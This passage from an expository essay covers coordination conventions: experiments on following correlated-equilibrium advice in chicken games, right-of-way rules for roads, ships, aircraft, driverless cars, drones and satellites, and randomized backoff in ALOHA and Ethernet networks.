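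People followed about 80% of the advice. They earned well above the mixed equilibrium but less than they would have if everyone had always obeyed. To find out why people sometimes disobeyed, Cason and Sharma had some of them play against robots that always followed the advice. These people followed it too, either because they trusted the robot to obey or because they didn't mind losing to something with no use for the money. So in another version, a second person received whatever the robot earned, and people still followed the advice. Cason and Sharma concluded that people had disobeyed because they doubted that their human rivals would obey, not because they resented the rivals' winnings.

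The payoffs show why a little doubt about the rival's obedience could matter so much. When a player hears "yield", the probability that the rival has heard "hold firm" is 0.6. If the rival is certain to obey, yielding and holding firm both average 21 points. If rivals follow only 80% of their advice, the chance of meeting a firm one falls to 56%, and holding firm averages 22.8 points against 22.2 for yielding. Under these odds, both players are told to yield as often as the obedience condition allows, which leaves no room for error.

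### Good advice and bad advice

Duffy and Feltovich asked whether people would follow any advice that forms a correlated equilibrium, or only advice that makes them better off. Their 192 participants, mostly undergraduates at the University of Pittsburgh, played 40 rounds of chicken, 20 of them with advice. If one player held firm and the other yielded, the firm player earned 9 and the other earned 3. Each earned 7 if both yielded and 0 if both held firm. In the mixed equilibrium, each player holds firm 40% of the time and earns 5.4 on average.

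Each participant received one of four kinds of advice:

- The coin always advised one player to hold firm and the other to yield.
- The "good" advice used Aumann's three cards, so it also advised both to yield a third of the time.
- The "bad" advice told both to hold firm one time in five and never told both to yield. It is still a correlated equilibrium.
- The "very good" advice told both to yield eight times in ten. It would pay the most if everyone obeyed, but it isn't an equilibrium. A player who hears "yield" can expect 8 points from holding firm and about 6.6 from yielding.

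| Advice | Average points if all obey | Advice followed | Advice that mixed-equilibrium play would match by chance | Average points earned | Rounds ending in a crash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | – | – | 5.39 | 15.9% |
| Coin | 6.00 | 67% | 50% | 5.65 | 11.3% |
| Good | 6.33 | 73% | 53% | 5.44 | 14.0% |
| Bad | 4.80 | 54% | 48% | 5.18 | 19.2% |
| Very good | 6.80 | 60% | 58% | 5.35 | 16.9% |

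People followed the coin and the good advice much more often than chance would explain, but they gained little. The coin raised average earnings by about a quarter of a point, and none of the differences in earnings between kinds of advice was statistically significant. Because the study had only four sessions of each kind, the main test of whether people followed advice more often than chance predicts could not produce a p-value below 1/16, which misses the usual threshold of 1/20.

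The very good advice tested whether people were just trying to please the experimenters. At first, participants followed about three-quarters of its instructions to yield, but by the last rounds they followed just over half, apparently because they had learned that obeying didn't benefit them.

Duffy and Feltovich conclude that it is hard to get people to follow advice that would leave them worse off than having none. But the bad advice also stops being worth following at an unusually low rate of disobedience. A player should hold firm only if the rival will do so less than 40% of the time. If rivals disobey equally often whatever they are told, holding firm when the coin advises it is worthwhile as long as no more than 40% of rivals disobey. With the bad advice, the limit is 20%, and in the experiment people didn't follow 46% of it. People who followed more of the coin's advice or the good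 advice earned more, but those who followed more of the bad advice did not. The experiment therefore shows that strangers don't easily start a bad convention, but not that people would abandon one that everyone already obeyed.

### When the loser gets much less

A fair coin gives both players the same expected payoff but leaves one better off after each toss. Anbarcı, Feltovich and Gürdal (2018), in *Payoff inequity reduces the effectiveness of correlated–equilibrium recommendations*, tested whether the size of that gap affects whether people follow advice on how to play. They recruited 288 people, mostly undergraduates, at Boğaziçi University in Istanbul. If one player held firm and the other yielded, the first got the larger payoff and the second a smaller one. If both made the same choice, they got nothing. The advice always told one player to hold firm and the other to yield, and each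 player was equally likely to get the better role.

Each session used one of six pairs of payoffs. In every case, a player who expected the rival to obey would earn more by obeying too.

| Winner's and loser's payoffs | "Yield" advice followed | "Hold firm" advice followed | Average earned with advice (estimate) | Mixed equilibrium | Share of rivals backing down above which refusing to yield pays |
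| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 13 and 1 | 41% | 92% | 3.0 | 0.9 | 7% |
| 10 and 1 | 47% | 87% | 2.8 | 0.9 | 9% |
| 7 and 1 | 58% | 91% | 2.3 | 0.9 | 13% |
| 10 and 4 | 67% | 94% | 4.6 | 2.9 | 29% |
| 13 and 7 | 79% | 87% | 7.6 | 4.6 | 35% |
| 10 and 7 | 84% | 92% | 7.2 | 4.1 | 41% |

The estimated earnings are based on how often players made each choice and how closely the choices in a pair were linked. Advice accounted for only part of the gain over the mixed equilibrium. With payoffs of 13 and 1, people without advice held firm less often than the equilibrium predicts and already earned about 2.2 each.

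Nearly everyone accepted the favourable role, but acceptance of the unfavourable one fell from 84% to 41% as the loser's share shrank. Anbarcı and colleagues attribute this to inequity aversion, a dislike of ending up with less than the other person. Someone with a strong enough aversion would rather both people got nothing than accept the smaller share.

Doubt that rivals will follow the signal would produce the same pattern. A player who hears "yield" but holds firm gains only if the rival, who heard "hold firm", backs down. The last column shows the share of rivals who would have to back down before refusing became the better choice, which is the loser's payoff divided by the sum of the two payoffs. In the two most unequal games, a larger share did back down, so refusing earned slightly more money than yielding.

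The fairness explanation depends on the loser's payoff divided by the gap between the two payoffs. Both ratios rise when the loser's payoff is a larger fraction of the winner's. The two explanations therefore rank the six games in the same order, so the ranking is not evidence for one over the other.

Other results suggest that doubt isn't the whole explanation. With payoffs of 10 and 4, a third of players refused to yield although only 6% of rivals backed down. Later in the experiment, the computer picked one player in each pair to decide whether they would both get advice. When the payoffs were 10 and 1 and that player asked for advice, rivals who heard "hold firm" did so 98% of the time. Yielding was then worth almost 1 point and refusing about 0.2, yet half of the players refused. Playing the unequal games against Cason and Sharma's obedient robots would be a cleaner test.

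Players who could choose whether to get advice asked for it 78% of the time, and no less often when the payoffs were very unequal. Some of them may not have foreseen how they would feel about losing. People seem warier when they can't change their minds afterwards. According to Anbarcı and colleagues, Georgalos and colleagues let people choose whether to be bound by a device's recommendation, and most chose not to be.

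Each player's chance of getting the better role seems to matter less. Anbarcı and colleagues report that Kurz, Orland and Posadzy varied this chance and found little effect on whether people followed the device's advice. This fits the earlier theoretical result that a convention based on a biased coin can be as stable as one based on a fair coin. In these experiments, people objected more to how little the loser got than to how often they lost.

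### Signals without a fixed meaning

People in these experiments were advised what to do. Most natural signals carry no instructions, so the people using them must first agree on what they mean. Duffy, Lai and Lim (2016) studied how this happens in *Coordination via correlation*. Two players earned money only if they chose the same option, X or Y. X paid the first player 9 and the second 3, and Y paid the reverse. If the players randomized separately, each would get 2.25 on average in equilibrium, while following a shared coin toss would give each an average of 6.

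Before each round, both players saw the same random message, which was the letter X or Y for some groups and @ or # for others. In theory, the choice of symbols makes no difference, because under Myerson's revelation principle, plain instructions can support any pattern of play that arbitrary messages can. But a player who sees @ also has to guess what the other player thinks it means.

Duffy and colleagues found that people coordinated more easily with the letters, especially when they met a new partner each round. People with the symbols also learned to use them, but the meanings varied between groups. The letter X always came to mean option X, while @ meant one option in some groups and the other option in others. Either meaning would have worked equally well, as with the rule for who calls back after a dropped telephone call.

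Pairs who stayed together often ignored the messages and took turns getting the better payoff, which also earns each player 6 on average. Taking turns requires only remembering who won last time, so a shared signal is most useful to people who won't meet again.

In economics, a sunspot is a public signal that has no bearing on the economy itself but that people act on because they expect others to. Duffy and colleagues report that participants in market experiments use such signals only when doing so pays and there is a clear precedent for how to interpret them. Both sides of a contest therefore need to see the signal and to know, and expect each other to know, which of them it favours.

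### Learning without a signal

Regret matching, Hart and Mas-Colell's learning rule, should bring players close to a correlated equilibrium without any advice. In *On the empirical relevance of correlated equilibrium*, Friedman, Rabanal and colleagues (2022) tested whether people's play comes close to one. They recruited 274 people for two games, 136 of them for chicken. In chicken, if one player held firm and the other yielded, the firm player got 600 and the other got 200. Each got 500 if both yielded and 100 if both held firm. The average payoff in the mixed equilibrium is 350 per player.

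Each pair stayed together for 50 rounds before everyone got a new partner. The screen showed a bar for each action. In one version, the bars compared what players had earned with what they would have earned in the same rounds by making the other choice, which is roughly the comparison regret matching uses. In the other, the bars showed the average each action had earned. Some players saw little besides the bars, while others also saw the payoffs and their partners' choices and earnings.

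The table covers the last 30 rounds of each match. I have estimated the average earnings from the outcomes.

| What players saw | Both held firm | One yielded | Both yielded | Average points (estimate) | Pairs within the range of correlated equilibrium payoffs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What the other choice would have earned | 7% | 85% | 7% | 385 | 57% |
| What each choice had earned | 12% | 49% | 39% | 405 | 36% |
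| The first, plus the partner's results | 17% | 26% | 58% | 405 | 17% |
| The second, plus the partner's results | 23% | 34% | 44% | 375 | 28% |

About 27% of possible payoff pairs lie within the correlated equilibrium range, so only the first two groups did better than chance. In the first group, the same player usually held firm round after round while the other yielded. The winner got 600 a round and the loser 200, but the loser's screen did not show the difference.

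When players could see their partners' results, both yielded more often. This fairer outcome isn't an equilibrium of a single round, but partners who meet repeatedly can retaliate if one of them stops yielding. The players may have disliked the inequality, or they may simply have noticed that they could get 500 each. They also crashed more often, so they were worse at settling who should yield.

In the second game, each player chose one of three actions. If they chose the same one, both got nothing; otherwise, one got 200 and the other 100. Players who choose at random average 100 each, and players who never match average 150. The outcomes imply that people averaged about 117 to 128, depending on what they saw, so they avoided matching better than independent players would, without any advice. Friedman and colleagues therefore found the clearest benefit in a game where the players had no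 obvious way to settle into fixed roles or cooperate by both yielding.

### Colours, labels and possession

Players in these experiments often differed in ways that had nothing to do with the payoffs. In Duffy and Feltovich's rounds without advice, one player in each pair was the row player and the other the column player. Play stayed close to the mixed equilibrium in seven of the sixteen sessions. Column players did better in six of the others, and row players in three. This is a weak version of what a theory of arbitrary conventions predicts, since the favoured side differed between sessions. The sessions were too short to show whether a firm rule would have developed.

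The right to ask for advice may also have served as a label. Anbarcı and colleagues found that when the player with this right chose not to ask, that player held firm more often than the other in five of the six games. The statistical evidence was strongest when the payoffs were 10 and 4 or 10 and 7. When they were 13 and 1, the other player held firm more often, but that difference could easily have been chance. Declining the advice could also have signaled an intention to hold firm, so the label alone may not explain the effect.

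Hargreaves Heap and Varoufakis (2002) tested labels directly in *Some Experimental Evidence on the Evolution of Discrimination, Co-operation and Perceptions of Fairness*. They randomly gave people playing a hawk-dove game a red or blue label and let them see each opponent's colour. The colours had no effect on the payoffs, but within a single session players of one colour came to hold firm against players of the other, who yielded. Models of arbitrary labels predict this for groups that differ in nothing else. In a version with a third, cooperative move, people with the losing colour often cooperated with one another. This is relevant to whether a disadvantaged group could organize against a convention, though cooperating for a better payoff is easier than refusing to yield when that means a fight.

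A prominent label can also fail to coordinate people when their interests differ slightly. Anbarcı and colleagues describe an experiment by Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008) in which two people had to choose the same option from a set where one had a more prominent name. When every option paid each player 5, people usually chose the prominent one and succeeded. When the two players each earned slightly more from opposite options, 5.1 rather than 5, coordination nearly collapsed. The extra 0.1 probably gave each player a second way to choose and a reason to wonder which one the other would use. It is unlikely to have caused much resentment.

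Possession might work better than a name because people already know which side it favours. In *The Territorial Foundations of Human Property*, DeScioli and Wilson (2011) had people compete for resources in a virtual world where they could fight at some loss to themselves. They concluded that people use a convention of respecting ownership to limit such fighting. But the participants had spent their lives learning not to take other people's things, while players with red and blue labels had no such ready-made rule. To test whether possession is arbitrary, an experimenter would have to see whether people could learn just as easily to let intruders win.

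### What was at stake

Across these experiments, people are most likely to follow a signal that would still be worth following if some of their rivals ignored it. They also need to know what the signal means, and they are less willing to follow it when the loser gets very little. People failed to follow even the most successful advice in Duffy and Feltovich's experiment about a quarter of the time.

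Participants played for small amounts of money. Duffy and Feltovich's participants earned about $15 each. Anbarcı and colleagues paid an average of 22.48 Turkish lira when a university cafeteria lunch cost 6 to 10. Under their most unequal payoffs, a player who refused to yield gave up at most one lira, worth 30 to 45 US cents, and only one round in nine counted for payment. Refusing an unfair result is easy when so little money is at stake. People might follow the signal more readily if refusing could cost them a week's wages, but a larger prize could also make losing harder to accept.

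Crashing was also safer than a real fight. It usually paid nothing or a few points, so players missed a gain but didn't lose money they already had. The experiments are therefore weak evidence of how people behave when a mistake could injure them.

Almost nobody in these experiments was a permanent loser. The computer usually gave players a new chance at the better role every round, and everyone could leave after an hour or so with some money. Even the players who kept yielding in Friedman and colleagues' experiment got a new partner after 50 rounds. The coloured labels came closest to creating a lasting disadvantage, but they lasted only for the session. Grafen's desperado has no future worth protecting, and an experiment would have to make losses much longer-lasting or much more serious to put anyone in that position.

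## Right-of-way rules on roads, at sea and in the air

Drivers, ships' officers and pilots face contests like those in laboratory games, but they risk lives rather than a few cents, usually against strangers and sometimes with seconds to decide. Right-of-way rules determine who goes and who gives way. Because a crash is far worse than a short wait, almost any cue that both sides can read will work. Roles also change constantly, with a driver who waits at one junction going first at the next, so few road users become desperados in Grafen's sense.

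### On the road

A traffic light is a standard example of a correlating device. It shows green to one stream of traffic and red to the other, then swaps them. At each change it usually shows red to both for a second or so, to let late cars clear the junction. Engineers give busier roads longer greens, but which of any two drivers gets the green is close to random.

Where there are no lights or signs, drivers in much of continental Europe yield to traffic from the right. The rule needs no equipment that could break down, but it fails when four cars reach a crossroads together, because each has another car on its right and all four drivers should wait. They resolve this by waving each other through or edging forward.

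At the all-way stops common in North America, every driver stops and then goes in order of arrival. If two arrive together, the driver on the right usually goes first. This is close to the Bourgeois rule, with first arrival in place of ownership. As with ownership, two drivers can both believe they were first, but because both have just stopped, a mistake usually does no more than dent a bumper.

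The choice of which side of the road to drive on is often arbitrary. Sweden switched from the left to the right on 3 September 1967. Crashes fell for some weeks, presumably because nervous drivers took more care, and then returned to about their earlier level.

Roundabouts are an exception, because the choice of rule isn't arbitrary. Giving priority to either entering or circling drivers would settle who goes first, but only priority for circling drivers keeps the roundabout moving. Drivers entering British roundabouts used to push in front of those already circling, who then couldn't get out, and in heavy traffic the roundabout locked up. Trials at existing roundabouts found less delay and fewer injuries when entering drivers gave way, and Britain made that the general rule in 1966.

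### At sea

The International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea, or COLREGs, date in their present form from 1972. For ships under power that can see each other, the roles depend on how they meet:

- **Head-on:** Both ships turn to starboard (right) and pass port side to port side. Neither has priority.
- **Crossing:** The ship that has the other on its starboard side keeps out of the way and avoids crossing ahead if it can.
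- **Overtaking:** The overtaking ship keeps clear until it is well past, even if the encounter comes to look like a crossing along the way.

Every ship carries a red light on its port side and a green one on its starboard side. When two ships cross at night, the officer who must give way sees the other ship's red light, and the other officer sees a green one.

Briggs and Hamblen, two judges of the UK Supreme Court, call the ships in a crossing the "give-way vessel" and the "stand-on vessel". The stand-on vessel has a duty as well as a privilege. Under *Rule 17*, this duty has three stages:

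1. While the other ship is supposed to keep clear, the stand-on vessel keeps its course and speed.
2. Once it becomes apparent that the other ship isn't taking proper action, the stand-on vessel may avoid the collision by its own manoeuvre.
3. Once the ships are so close that the give-way vessel can't avoid a collision alone, the stand-on vessel must do whatever best helps to avoid it.

In the first stage, the ship with right of way must keep its course and speed. A large ship takes a long time to turn or stop, so the officer on the give-way ship plans around the other ship's expected path. If the ship with right of way turned early, it might turn into the gap that the give-way ship was aiming for.

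The later stages apply when the give-way ship disobeys, and their timing involves a trade-off. If stand-on ships always swerved early, a give-way ship in a hurry could keep going and rely on the other to avoid a collision, but if they never swerved, one inattentive officer could sink both ships. According to the U.S. Coast Guard (1973), the 1972 revision moved towards caution by letting the stand-on vessel act somewhat earlier than before. The rule contains no distances, so each officer judges when the next stage begins.

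Even in the second stage, a stand-on vessel under power should avoid turning to port for a ship on its own port side if possible. The give-way vessel, if it finally acts, will probably turn to starboard to pass behind, and a port turn by the stand-on vessel would bring the two back together. The US inland version, reproduced in FindLaw's *Action by stand-on vessel*, contains the same warning and adds that the give-way vessel must still keep clear.

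In fog, when officers can see the other ship only on radar, neither ship has priority. Both must go at a safe speed and take their own action to avoid a collision. The crossing rule depends on each officer being able to see which way the other ship is heading and to assume that the other officer can do the same.

### In the air

The rules of the air resemble those at sea. When two aircraft of the same kind converge at about the same height, the one on the other's right has priority. Pilots who meet head-on both turn right, and an overtaking pilot keeps clear. When two aircraft approach to land, the lower one goes first. A pilot could exploit that by diving, so the US regulation forbids using the rule to cut in front of an aircraft on its final approach.

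Airliners close on each other too fast for pilots to rely on looking out of the window. Controllers on the ground keep them apart, and an onboard system called TCAS (Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System) acts as the last resort. It works in steps:

1. TCAS sends radio queries to the transponders of nearby aircraft, which reply with their height. It uses the replies to estimate how soon each could come dangerously close.
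2. If the danger grows, it warns the pilots that there is traffic nearby.
3. Between about 15 and 35 seconds before the closest approach, it tells the pilots to climb or descend, whichever would separate the aircraft more.
4. It sends its choice to the other aircraft's TCAS, which then has to choose the opposite direction.
5. If both systems pick the same direction at the same moment, the one whose transponder has the higher identification number reverses its choice.

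The tie-breaker is arbitrary in Maynard Smith and Parker's sense, because the number has nothing to do with speed, size or need. It is also almost permanent. Countries receive these numbers in blocks, and every US number is higher than every British one, so in a tie between a US and a British airliner, the US one always reverses. Neither crew has reason to mind, because climbing and descending are about equally good for both.

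The table separates arbitrary cues from those that depend on the situation or the craft.

| Cue | Who gives way | Arbitrary? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Side of approach, for cars, ships and aircraft | Usually the one with the other on its right | Yes |
| Arrival order at an all-way stop | The later arrival | Largely, though it also limits waiting |
| Wind direction, for sailing boats with the wind on opposite sides | The boat with the wind on its port side | Yes |
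| Transponder number | The higher number reverses | Yes |
| Position at a roundabout | The driver entering | No, the reverse rule causes jams |
| Overtaking | The one behind | No, it can see the other and choose its moment |
| Height on approach to land | The higher aircraft | No, the lower one has less room |
| Type of craft | Usually the more manoeuvrable, such as a motor ship meeting a sailing boat | No |

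Right-of-way rules generally apply cues based on ability first and use arbitrary cues only between equals. A pilot of a powered aircraft gives way to a glider or a balloon on either side, and considers which side the other aircraft is on only when both are of the same kind. In traffic, the party that can yield most easily does so, whereas among animals the stronger contestant tends to win.

### What law adds to convention

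Crash records seldom separate the effect of a priority rule from the effects of other changes made at the same time. The Dover Strait had 60 collisions between 1956 and 1960, and 16 in a similar period twenty years later, after authorities had introduced separate lanes for each direction. But radar and monitoring from the shore had also improved.

*Crash Reductions Related to Traffic Signal Removal in Philadelphia* (Persaud et al., 1997) examined 199 junctions on one-way streets where the city had replaced lights with all-way stop signs, and estimated that the change reduced crashes by about 24%. Order of arrival at a stop sign assigns roles less clearly than a light does, so clarity is not all that matters for safety. Crashes most likely fell because everyone now had to slow down, including drivers who would have raced through a yellow light. The result applies to quiet junctions, and arrival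 order would work badly on a six-lane road.

Red-light cameras add a penalty for running a red light without changing the convention. *Safety Evaluation of Red-Light Cameras* (Council and colleagues, 2005) covered 132 junctions in seven US areas. Right-angle crashes fell by about 25%, while rear-end crashes rose by about 15%, probably because more drivers braked hard. So the convention alone had not stopped some drivers from running red lights. A driver who enters just after the light turns red isn't necessarily misjudging the contest, since the cross traffic hasn't started moving yet.

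Law matters most when a crash would hurt one side much more than the other. Suppose a lorry driver should yield to a cyclist. In invented figures, pushing through saves the driver a few seconds, worth 1, while hitting the cyclist would mean losing 20 in delay and repairs, leaving aside conscience and the courts. The cyclist, who could die, brakes 97 times in 100 despite having priority. Pushing through therefore brings an average gain of 0.97 against an average loss of 0.6, so the driver does better to push through. If the prospect of prosecution raises the loss from a collision to 2,000, the average loss is 60, and the driver does better to yield. The same logic applies whenever the party with priority is too vulnerable to insist on it.

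The evidence on liability is mixed. Some US states limited injured people's right to sue by adopting no-fault insurance, under which each driver's own insurer pays. Cohen and Dehejia (2004) concluded in *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities* that this increased traffic deaths, but other studies have found no effect.

Courts also punish favoured parties who rely too heavily on their priority. The judgment by Briggs and Hamblen concerned the 2015 collision of a container ship, the *Ever Smart*, with a tanker, the *Alexandra 1*, just outside a dredged channel in the Persian Gulf. Lower courts had held that the crossing rules didn't apply, but the Supreme Court disagreed, making the tanker the give-way vessel. When the case returned to the lower court, the judge still put 70% of the blame on the container ship, mainly because it was going too fast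 and its crew kept a poor lookout. A convention only has to determine who goes first, but the law can also require that party to keep watching.

### When two instructions conflict

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a DHL cargo jet were converging at the same height over Überlingen in southern Germany. A controller in Zurich was working two screens alone, with part of his warning system disabled for maintenance, and noticed the danger late. With 43 seconds left, he told the Tupolev's crew to descend.

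Seven seconds later, TCAS correctly coordinated the two aircraft, telling the Tupolev to climb and the cargo jet to descend. The cargo crew followed TCAS, but the Tupolev crew followed the controller, who repeated his instruction to descend because he didn't know about the TCAS advice. Both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

Either the controller's instructions or TCAS would have kept the aircraft apart if both crews had obeyed the same one, but the crews had no shared rule about which came first. The Tupolev's manual treated the controller's instructions as the most important protection and TCAS as an additional aid, whereas the cargo crew had learned to follow TCAS. German investigators blamed the unclear international rules along with failures at the Zurich control centre. Seventeen months earlier, two Japan Airlines jets had nearly collided after one crew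 followed a controller's instruction to descend against TCAS advice to climb, and about 100 people were hurt.

In 2003, the International Civil Aviation Organization made it explicit that pilots should follow their collision-avoidance system, TCAS, even if a controller tells them otherwise. This rule about which convention takes priority isn't arbitrary, because TCAS has more recent information than the controller and coordinates both aircraft.

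Even a clear instruction works only if pilots obey it. Kuchar and Drumm (2007), in *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System*, compared TCAS advice with radar tracks around Boston. About one pilot in eight responded as quickly and strongly as the designers had assumed, and about a quarter moved in the direction opposite to the advice. Some of them had probably seen the other aircraft and judged the advice unnecessary, which is dangerous when the other pilot is relying on the paired instruction.

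Driverless cars have a similar problem with police officers, whose hand signals override lights and signs but must be remembered once the officer is out of sight. Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Alphabet, issued a recall in November 2026 partly because of junctions that people were directing by hand. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, summarizing the company's filing, describes a crash in May in which a Waymo stopped at an officer's signal. Crossing traffic then hid the officer, the junction looked clear, and the car moved forward into another vehicle.

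### A power cut in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. In California, the fallback convention is to treat a dark signal as an all-way stop, and Waymo's cars followed it too. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

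But the cars sometimes asked a remote worker to confirm that it was safe to go. As the outage continued, so many asked at once that requests queued up and cars waited at junctions for an answer. The Voice of San Francisco reports that Waymo has about 70 remote assistants, based in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines, and that just over 800 of its cars entered the affected area. The company's data showed 1,593 stoppages. Wang (2026) notes in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* that each lasted at least two minutes. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority puts the number of stalled cars at over 1,500, but that seems to confuse stoppages with cars, some of which stopped more than once.

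The Transportation Authority says that workers had to retrieve Waymos by hand at least 63 times, and that the cars delayed one ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires. A city employee who called Waymo's emergency hotline spent 53 minutes on hold.

Waymo attributes most of the gridlock to the dark signals, which is plausible but also convenient for the company. Its own failure had less to do with the convention than with the safeguard added to it, which lets cars request help from a small group of assistants. On an ordinary day, the requests come at different times and the assistants can handle them one by one, but during the outage hundreds of cars needed help at once. Waymo says it can now tell the whole fleet about a regional outage so that cars don't need to request help. This removes the queue of requests, but it depends on the company noticing the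 outage and describing it correctly.

Cars can also get stuck where no ordinary priority rule helps. KTVU's *Waymo standoff in San Francisco goes viral, company responds* describes two Waymos that touched at low speed while turning around on a dead-end street. A third, coming downhill, couldn't get past until a worker arrived. With human drivers, one of them would probably have reversed.

### Cars that always give way

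A driver who always yields prevents crashes but invites others to take advantage. In *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities*, Adam Millard-Ball (2018) modelled encounters between pedestrians and cars as a game of chicken. He concluded that pedestrians could cross in front of cautious driverless cars with impunity, because they would know the cars would stop. This might make cities better places to walk, but it would slow the cars in busy areas, which could put people off using them.

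Suppose a pedestrian values not having to wait at 1 and would lose 100,000 by being hit. Stepping out is worthwhile only if the chance that the car fails to stop is below about 1 in 100,000. Many drivers look at their phones or misjudge distances, so a sensible pedestrian waits, sometimes even with the legal right of way. The risk of human error deters pedestrians as a threat would, although drivers don't intend it as one. If a driverless car's chance of failing to stop is below that threshold, the pedestrian does better to cross.

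In one family of models of driverless cars, two road users approach the same point and decide at each step whether to slow down. The modellers conclude that a car must keep some chance of not yielding, or others will exploit it every time. Few companies could defend programming a car to risk hitting people. One team proposed milder penalties, including a small water pistol for use on assertive pedestrians. Legal fines could also deter people from exploiting the cars. With the payoffs above, if police impose a fine of 50 on one offender in twenty, the average penalty is 2.5, which is more than an offender gains by not waiting.

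The theory that pedestrians will exploit driverless cars has limited direct evidence. Rothenbücher and colleagues (*Ghost Driver*, 2016) hid a driver inside a costume that looked like a car seat, so that the car seemed driverless. Most pedestrians treated it much like any other car. But they had met it only once, and people must learn what a car will do before they can exploit it. They will have more incentive to learn as driverless cars become common.

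### Drones, crewless ships and satellites

Under current US rules, small drones yield to every other aircraft, which is simple but requires someone nearby to watch for traffic. In August 2025, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proposed rules, called Part 108, for drones that fly beyond their operator's sight. These drones would yield to crewed aircraft that broadcast their position electronically. In many areas away from airports, a pilot who doesn't broadcast would have to keep clear of the drones instead.

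This cue depends on how easily the drone can detect the aircraft, not on strength or manoeuvrability. Pilots can gain the right of way by buying a transmitter, which makes the rule less harsh than one based on a permanent label. Until they do, they must yield even though they are less able to do so than the drone's operator, because a small drone is very hard to see from a cockpit.

More than half of about 3,100 substantive comments on the FAA's proposed drone rule concerned right of way, by the agency's count (DroneXL, 2026). The agency took further comments until 11 February 2026, focusing on right of way and on how drones detect other aircraft, according to Crowell & Moring's *FAA Invites Fresh Input on Expansive Drone Rule*. CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* reports that a draft went to the White House's regulatory office in July. Ryan's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*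 (2026) reports that the draft was still under review on 3 December, so who yields to whom remained unsettled.

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted a safety code for autonomous ships in May 2026. The text in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026) requires an autonomous ship to follow the COLREGs, like any other ship, and the people in control of it must be able to override its navigation system immediately. According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), the code covers cargo ships and took effect on 1 July, but countries need not apply it. IMO expects to adopt a binding version by July 2030, to take effect in 2032.

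Keeping one set of rules means an officer on an ordinary ship doesn't have to know whether a computer is steering the other ship. But programmers have to turn phrases such as "as soon as it becomes apparent" into numbers. If one company's software starts the second stage of Rule 17 at two miles and another's at half a mile, ships obeying the same rule could behave quite differently.

No general right-of-way rule exists in orbit. Law firm CMS's *Navigating the Orbital Superhighway* (February 2026) describes a crowded environment without a legal framework for collisions, where SpaceX's Starlink satellites alone made more than 50,000 avoidance manoeuvres in 2024. GMV's *Space traffic management* (August 2026) reports that operators still don't always share common rules. They mostly settle encounters by contacting each other. In 2019, the European Space Agency moved a satellite out of a Starlink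 satellite's way after SpaceX staff missed messages about the rising risk of collision.

People in the industry have suggested several cues for deciding which spacecraft should give way. SpaceNews reported that the Space Safety Coalition published voluntary rules in 2023 that sort objects into five classes, from those that can't manoeuvre to crewed spacecraft. It also reported a SpaceX engineer's suggestion that satellites still climbing to their final orbit should avoid those already in place, which resembles respect for ownership.

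The choice of rule affects which operators have to manoeuvre, which uses fuel and can interrupt a satellite's work. *Exploring the Effectiveness of Maneuvering Guidelines for Space Traffic Management* describes a simulation that applied different priority rules to a recent catalogue of objects in orbit. The rules differed in efficiency and in how evenly they spread the manoeuvres among operators. Making the lighter satellite move gave a more even spread. Under that rule, though, an operator of small satellites would yield to the same heavy neighbour every time, whereas a rule based on arrival order can favour either operator in different encounters.

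Any of these rules would also require operators to agree that an encounter is dangerous. In 2021, China complained to the United Nations that its space station had twice had to avoid Starlink satellites, and the United States replied that neither approach had met its threshold for an emergency warning. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) cites their disagreement over such an encounter as evidence that states don't always agree on what is safe. Unlike drivers who see the same red light at a junction, satellite operators may be working from different data. Techstrong.it points out that tracking services can produce different estimates of the same encounter, and that military operators have reasons to keep their movements secret.

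The lack of a right-of-way rule in orbit also makes fault harder to establish. Under the 1972 Liability Convention, a state pays for damage that its satellite does to another state's satellite in orbit only if the state or those it is responsible for were at fault. Failing to give way is usually good evidence of fault on a road or at sea, but a satellite operator that stayed on course can argue that no rule required it to move.

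## Randomized backoff in networks and what selfish devices do to it

Satellite operators who expect a close approach usually have days to contact each other, but laptops and phones sharing a Wi-Fi channel have only millionths of a second to sort out which one transmits first. If two of them transmit at once, the receiver usually can't make out either message and both have to try again. Ordinary Wi-Fi has no central device that assigns turns, and the devices may be identical, so each waits a random time before transmitting. This method, called randomized backoff, requires every device to have its own source of randomness, which copies of a language model told to wait at random may lack.

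### From ALOHA to Wi-Fi

The University of Hawaii built one of the first such networks, ALOHA, around 1970 to link terminals on different islands by radio. A terminal sent a message whenever it had one. If no acknowledgement came back, the terminal treated the message as having collided with another, waited a random time and sent it again.

A later version divided time into slots, each long enough for one message. Suppose N stations each transmit in a given slot with probability p, independently of one another. The slot carries a message only if exactly one of them transmits, which has probability

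N × p × (1 − p)^(N − 1).

If each of N stations transmits in a slot with probability p, the chance that exactly one transmits, and so succeeds, is highest when p = 1/N. Two stations then succeed in half of the slots and ten stations in 39%. As N grows, the success rate falls towards 1/e, or about 37%. Cigler and Faltings (2014) give this as the limit for fully decentralized schemes like ALOHA in *Decentralized Anti-coordination Through Multi-agent Learning*. With many stations, about 37% of slots stay empty and 26% end in a collision. This waste comes from the stations choosing independently, as it does for players in the mixed equilibrium of the hawk-dove game.

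Stations rarely know how many others are competing, so they can't set p to 1/N. Ethernet, which engineers at Xerox developed in the 1970s for computers sharing a cable, uses collisions as a measure of crowding. A station that detects a collision stops and waits a random number of slots: 0 or 1 after the first collision, 0 to 3 after the second, 0 to 7 after the third, and so on up to 1,023. When two stations collide, their first retry collides with probability 1/2, the second, if needed, with probability 1/4, and the third with probability 1/8, so only one pair in 64 collides on all three retries.

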